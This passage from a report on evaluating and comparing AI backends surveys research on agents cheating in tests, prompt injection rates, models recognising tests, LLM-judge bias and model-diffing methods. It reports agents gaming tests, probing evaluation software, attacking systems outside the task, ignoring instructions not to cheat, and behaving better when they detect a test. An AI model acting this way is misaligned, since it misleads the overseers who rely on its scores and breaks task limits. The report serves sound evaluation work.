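| GPT-6.2 Sol | Private | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Private | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Private | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Private | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Public | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Private | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Private | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

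A model that rarely cheats may still be unsafe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the least resistant, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time when allowed 15 attempts. That rate isn't comparable with single-attempt rates, because an attack that works 17% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 94% of the time.

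Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the figures for five proprietary models on hacking tasks, with 475 runs each, and they range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers. AISI reads the logs by hand before it publishes a capability score.

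*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks each. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. An evaluator who compared only pass rates could therefore mistake a backend that cheated more for a more capable one.

Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. His strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and warned of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to. Some of these increases may be chance, because each model had 23 tasks and one extra case raises the rate by more than 4 points.

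*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the setting matters. Vaid ran experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

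An evaluator should give every run a clean workspace. If the second backend can find files left by the first, its cheating rate may partly reflect the first backend's behaviour.

### Does openness or the developer explain more?

In Gray Swan's results, all four open-weight models cheated more than the best proprietary ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. But proprietary models had the two highest rates. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how it behaves, so any link between openness and cheating has to come from how developers train open-weight models or from what hosts add.

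Deniz and colleagues' scores allow a rough check. They used the same tests on every model and left any content filters on. The table covers 19 of their highest-ranked models, from eight developers, and shows how much of the variance in scores disappears under each of two ways of grouping the models. DeepSeek-R1 counts as open-weight here because DeepSeek published its weights, although Deniz and colleagues list it as proprietary.

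| Grouping | Resisting jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests | Expected from random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight or proprietary | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Developer | 71% | 57% | 39% |

Whether a model is open-weight barely predicts how well it resists jailbreaks. Grouping models by developer explains 55% of the variance, against 50% for random groups, when the five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 count as one model. Counting them separately among the 19 models makes the developer seem to matter more, because their scores are nearly identical.

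Models from the same developer can differ as much as models from different developers. OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o scored 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks, while its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 91.9. Deniz and colleagues group gpt-oss-120b with Claude 4.5 among models that resist attacks well but refuse more harmless requests, and attribute this to its safety training. In Gray Swan's test, the rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers found no link between cheating and capability, and suspect training methods instead. Neither a model's licence nor its developer is a reliable guide to its behaviour, so a buyer has to test the exact version on offer.

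### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test higher than the real conversation in 83% of possible pairs, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

Two backends that behave identically in real use can score differently if one recognises tests more often. Suppose both cheat on 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never when they recognise a test. If A recognises 80% of tests and B recognises 20%, A will cheat in 2% of test runs and B in 8%. Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, stops models from memorising them but doesn't make an artificial scenario look real. Evaluators can build scenarios from real logs and check how often each model's output mentions being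 tested.

That last check works much better on open-weight models, because most proprietary ones don't show their full reasoning. This also makes cheating harder to detect. AISI tried asking models whether they had cheated and examining their reasoning, and neither method caught every case. Suppose a judge catches 90% of cheating when it can read the full reasoning and 60% when it can't. If an open-weight model and a proprietary model with hidden reasoning both cheat in 10% of runs, the open-weight model will appear to cheat in 9% and the proprietary one in 6%. A fair comparison should first score both backends on their actions and final answers alone, and report anything found in the reasoning separately.

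### Judges with preferences

Most of these tests rely on an LLM judge to decide what counts as refusal, deception or cheating. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own, so a Claude judge in Petri may score Claude too generously. Style can also affect a judge's decisions, especially when the judge sees little else. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the answer and not the request. A human reviewer agreed with the automated label on 72 of 105 answers from the three proprietary models. Most disagreements involved answers that offered safe help instead of a flat refusal.

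The wording of the judge's instructions is another source of error. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five judge models grade the same answers using five wordings of each instruction, which human reviewers considered equivalent (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*). They measured agreement with a form of kappa, which corrects for chance.

| Condition | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Same instruction repeated, temperature near 0 | 0.89 |
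| Human raters, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| LLM judges, reworded instructions | 0.40 |
| Same instruction repeated, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |

Rewording the instruction changed the verdicts about as much as raising the temperature to 0.7 did, and sometimes reversed the ranking of the models being judged. These tests measured answer quality, not safety. Judges were more consistent when they had something definite to check, such as whether the evidence supported an answer (0.69), than when they graded open-ended answers (0.28). A judge would therefore probably answer "Did the agent delete a file it did not own?" more consistently than "Did the agent behave responsibly?"

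An evaluator can average the verdicts over several wordings and use judges from more than one developer. People should also label a separate sample of answers from each backend, because a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it makes more errors on one backend than the other. A judge that misses a tenth of the refusals from both backends barely changes the comparison, but one that misses a tenth from one and a third from the other can reverse it.

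## Finding differences nobody thought to test for

Tests for refusals, guessing and cheating measure behaviour that somebody already suspected, but a new model can also change in ways nobody expected. In April 2025, OpenAI publicly released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that an automatic comparison with the previous version might have caught the change.

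A fixed test can also miss a change even when it covers the right subject. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared the open-weight Llama 3 8B with a copy in which they had edited ten facts. The two scored almost the same on a yes-or-no personality test. But when the edited copy wrote freely, it often changed the subject to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania.

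Final scores can also hide differences in how models work. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), an LLM judge rated GPT-5.4 successful on 88.6% of scientific tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83.9%, but Claude averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08.

Model diffing means searching for systematic differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. Some researchers do this by comparing the models' internal workings, which outsiders can't see in a proprietary model. Other methods use only the models' answers, so they can compare any two backends.

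### From paired answers to a tested hypothesis

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method in which a language model does most of the work:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences it notices, such as "Model A is more verbose".
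3. Software removes the names A and B, converts each difference into numbers that represent its meaning, and clusters similar ones. Without the names, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" fall into the same cluster.
4. The language model summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
5. The software looks up which model each difference referred to. It drops the cluster if less than 65% of the differences point to the same model.
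6. An LLM judge checks each hypothesis on the original pairs, and then on answers to 500 new prompts.

Suppose a cluster contains 40 remarks about verbosity. If 30 of them (75%) call A more verbose, the software keeps the hypothesis. If only 24 (60%) do, the software drops it because neither model is consistently more verbose.

The new prompts matter because a language model that is asked for differences will nearly always find some, and many will be coincidences. For each new pair, the judge decides which answer shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. It doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Kempf and colleagues then calculate

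frequency = pairs where the judge chose an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it chose the predicted model's answer / pairs where it chose an answer

They tried this on a copy of the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B that they had trained on risky financial advice. One hypothesis was that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The judge found a difference in only 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%), and the trained copy gave the worse advice in all 17 (an accuracy of 100%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. Another hypothesis, that the copy gives shorter answers, had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. Anyone who looked only at the most frequent differences would have noticed the shorter answers but could have missed the harmful advice.

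Earlier work combined the two measures in a score that amounts to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour scores 0.1 if it appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model, or if it appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time, barely better than chance. An evaluator looking for rare dangers therefore needs to see frequency and accuracy separately.

Kempf and colleagues also measure the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the answers they came from. Three language models rate how abstract each hypothesis is and how interesting it would be if true. These ratings are subjective, so they are more useful for ranking hypotheses than as absolute scores.

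*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) measures whether a description of how two models differ helps a reader predict one model's outputs from the other's. The paper tests this on small classifiers, not language models, and reports an overall accuracy of up to 80% for pairs that disagreed on 20–25% of cases. A reader who ignored the description and copied the first model's output would do about as well. The paper also reports accuracy on the cases where the models disagree, which is a better measure of whether the description helps.

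### Reading the answers through a sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of patterns:

list ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training forces nearly all the weights a₁, a₂ and so on to be zero, so only a few patterns are active at a time. As a result, many patterns each represent one recognisable thing, such as a mention of dogs or the start of a table. Researchers label a pattern by having a language model compare texts that activate it with texts that don't.

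In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to compare models without looking inside them. They run both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the autoencoder identifies which of 65,536 patterns each answer activates. If a pattern for table syntax appears in 140 of model A's 1,000 answers and 10 of model B's 1,000, the gap is 13 percentage points. A language model then generates hypotheses from the largest gaps, and a judge checks them.

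Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on two versions of Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer preview version used more tables. The language-model method described this as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method identified the vertical bars and hyphens that form a table. Using ordinary software to count, the researchers found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. Few accuracy tests would detect it, but it would matter to a company whose app can't display tables.

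Across three experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate. Jiang and colleagues, however, found larger differences with the autoencoder, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Its clearest advantage came when they compared one model with nine others. When they compared two sets of answers, the language-model methods covered about as many of the differences or slightly more. Someone choosing between two backends can therefore start with the language-model method, which is easier to set up. With many candidates, the autoencoder is cheaper because the reader model processes each answer only once.

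### Proprietary models against open-weight ones

Jiang and colleagues compared three models with nine others each, using 1,000 chat prompts. Each group included both proprietary and open-weight models. The table shows some habits that set each of the three models apart, and how much more often it showed them than the next model did.

| Model | Weights | Habit | Lead in points | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
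| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Private | Opens by eagerly agreeing to help | 50.9 | Qwen3-235B |
| Grok-4 | Private | Offers further help | 46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Private | Asks for more context | 45.6 | GPT-5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Public | Presents information in tables | 38.1 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Public | Contains corrupted characters | 35.4 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |

The method looks for habits that separate one model from all the others, so it would miss a habit that all the open-weight models shared. The corrupted characters may not come from gpt-oss-120b, since a host's server or the software that saved the answers could have introduced them. An evaluator should repeat the prompts on another host before attributing the characters to the model.

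In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied why people liked the open-weight Llama 3 70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which did better on traditional benchmarks. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Their system proposes scales such as "formal to friendly", and two LLM judges compare each pair of answers on them. The system then drops any scale on which the judges often disagree or the models hardly differ.

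Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and said less about ethics. Using such traits, VibeCheck identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, but predicted the voters' choice only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Style therefore explains some of Llama's popularity, but most individual votes are still hard to predict from it. The models differed less in style on science and coding questions than on writing tasks. Repeated runs can produce different scales, so the list from one run is incomplete.

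Some methods need models' word probabilities, not just their answers. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) gives two models the same existing text and compares the probability each assigns to every word. This reveals very specific differences, such as larger models being better at predicting archaic spellings. The paper tests only open-weight models (Llama 2 and OLMo 2), and few proprietary APIs provide these probabilities. Kempf and colleagues also used probabilities to look for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, but they mainly found formatting differences, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation.

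*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the internal workings of two models. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of patterns for both models, and the paper's version reserves some patterns for each model alone. Without looking specifically for censorship, the researchers found a pattern in Qwen3 8B linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. But Anthropic warns that one comparison can produce thousands of candidate differences, few of which may matter.

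| Method | What it needs from both models | Proprietary against open-weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model or autoencoder reading of answers | Answers | Yes |
| VibeCheck | Answers, plus preferences to explain what people like | Yes |
| BehaviorBox | Probabilities for every word of a given text | Rarely |
| Crosscoder | Internal activations | Only with the proprietary developer's cooperation |

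### A difference the prompts did not provoke

Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, but they did show that the training had side effects. The trained model gave shorter answers, repeated itself and invented more facts.

The models did assume a female user when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal this assumption. Even when each model answered those 57 prompts 200 times, both made the assumption in under 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. The judge was also inconsistent, counting nearly identical advice "especially for women" as an assumption in one answer but not in another. Even a better judge would have found little, because a method based only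 on answers can't detect a difference that the prompts don't bring out.

Pope and colleagues found the same dependence on prompts when they compared Llama 2 7B with a copy trained to forget Harry Potter. Their method also tests hypotheses on new answers and corrects for the number of tests. With prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed. With prompts that asked the models to complete sentences, many about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 passed. The copy more often left the sentence unfinished or got facts wrong. An evaluator who used only the personality prompts could have concluded that the training had no side effects.

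The best prompts therefore come from the role the backend will fill. Suppose a model gives bad advice on one in twenty pension questions, and one in fifty general prompts is about pensions. A thousand general prompts will contain about one example. If the method needs five examples to form a cluster, its chance of finding the problem is about 0.4%. A thousand pension questions would contain about 50 examples.

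A company can take such prompts from its own logs, with personal details removed, and add rare cases where a mistake would be serious. It can also start with a broad set and look for the kinds of prompts on which two backends differ, which *PromptSplit* (2026) aims to do.

An evaluator with access to the weights can sometimes find the trigger for a hidden behavior even when none of the test prompts contains it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks prompts by how unusual a suspect model's internal activity is compared with a reference model's. Prompts that only resemble the trigger can rank high even though the model's answers look normal. A language model then proposes a possible trigger and tests it with new prompts.

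### Separating style from substance

Many of the differences these methods find concern formatting or tone, which can differ obviously without affecting whether the answers are right. Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems that both had solved correctly. Llama used more headings and explained its steps at greater length, and VibeCheck could tell the two apart 97% of the time. LLM judges preferred GPT-4o's answers in 76% of cases, but one of the judges was GPT-4o.

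An evaluator can also ask both models for the same length and format, then repeat the search. If a difference disappears, a sentence in the system prompt may be enough to fix it. Length is especially important to control because a single difference in length can produce several hypotheses. The Qwen copy trained on financial advice averaged 68 tokens per answer, compared with 496 for the original, so it would also seem less detailed and less thorough.

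### Turning a discovery into a fixed test

A hypothesis that passes the check on new prompts may still combine several claims. Pope and colleagues, for example, confirmed a hypothesis that the Harry Potter copy gave incomplete, generic or incorrect answers. A judge could use that description to recognise the copy's answers even if only one part of it were true. The evaluator should split such a hypothesis and test each claim separately.

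Suppose the search suggests that backend B recommends risky investments more often than A. The evaluator could define the behaviour as advising someone to put most of their savings into one asset without mentioning the risk. The test then needs new prompts that invite this mistake and similar prompts that don't, to check whether B is just more willing to give advice of any kind. Ordinary software can count tables or words, but assessing advice about risk requires an LLM judge that people have checked.

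As with disagreement rates, running the whole search on two sets of answers from the same backend shows how many false alarms to expect.

For agents, a single prompt may not recreate the situation in which the difference appeared. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that builds tests from records of agents doing real work. The user describes a behaviour, and the system selects relevant records and cuts each one off at a chosen point, so that every model continues from the same history. The comparison is fair at that point, but the original agent took the earlier steps, and another model might never have reached the same situation.
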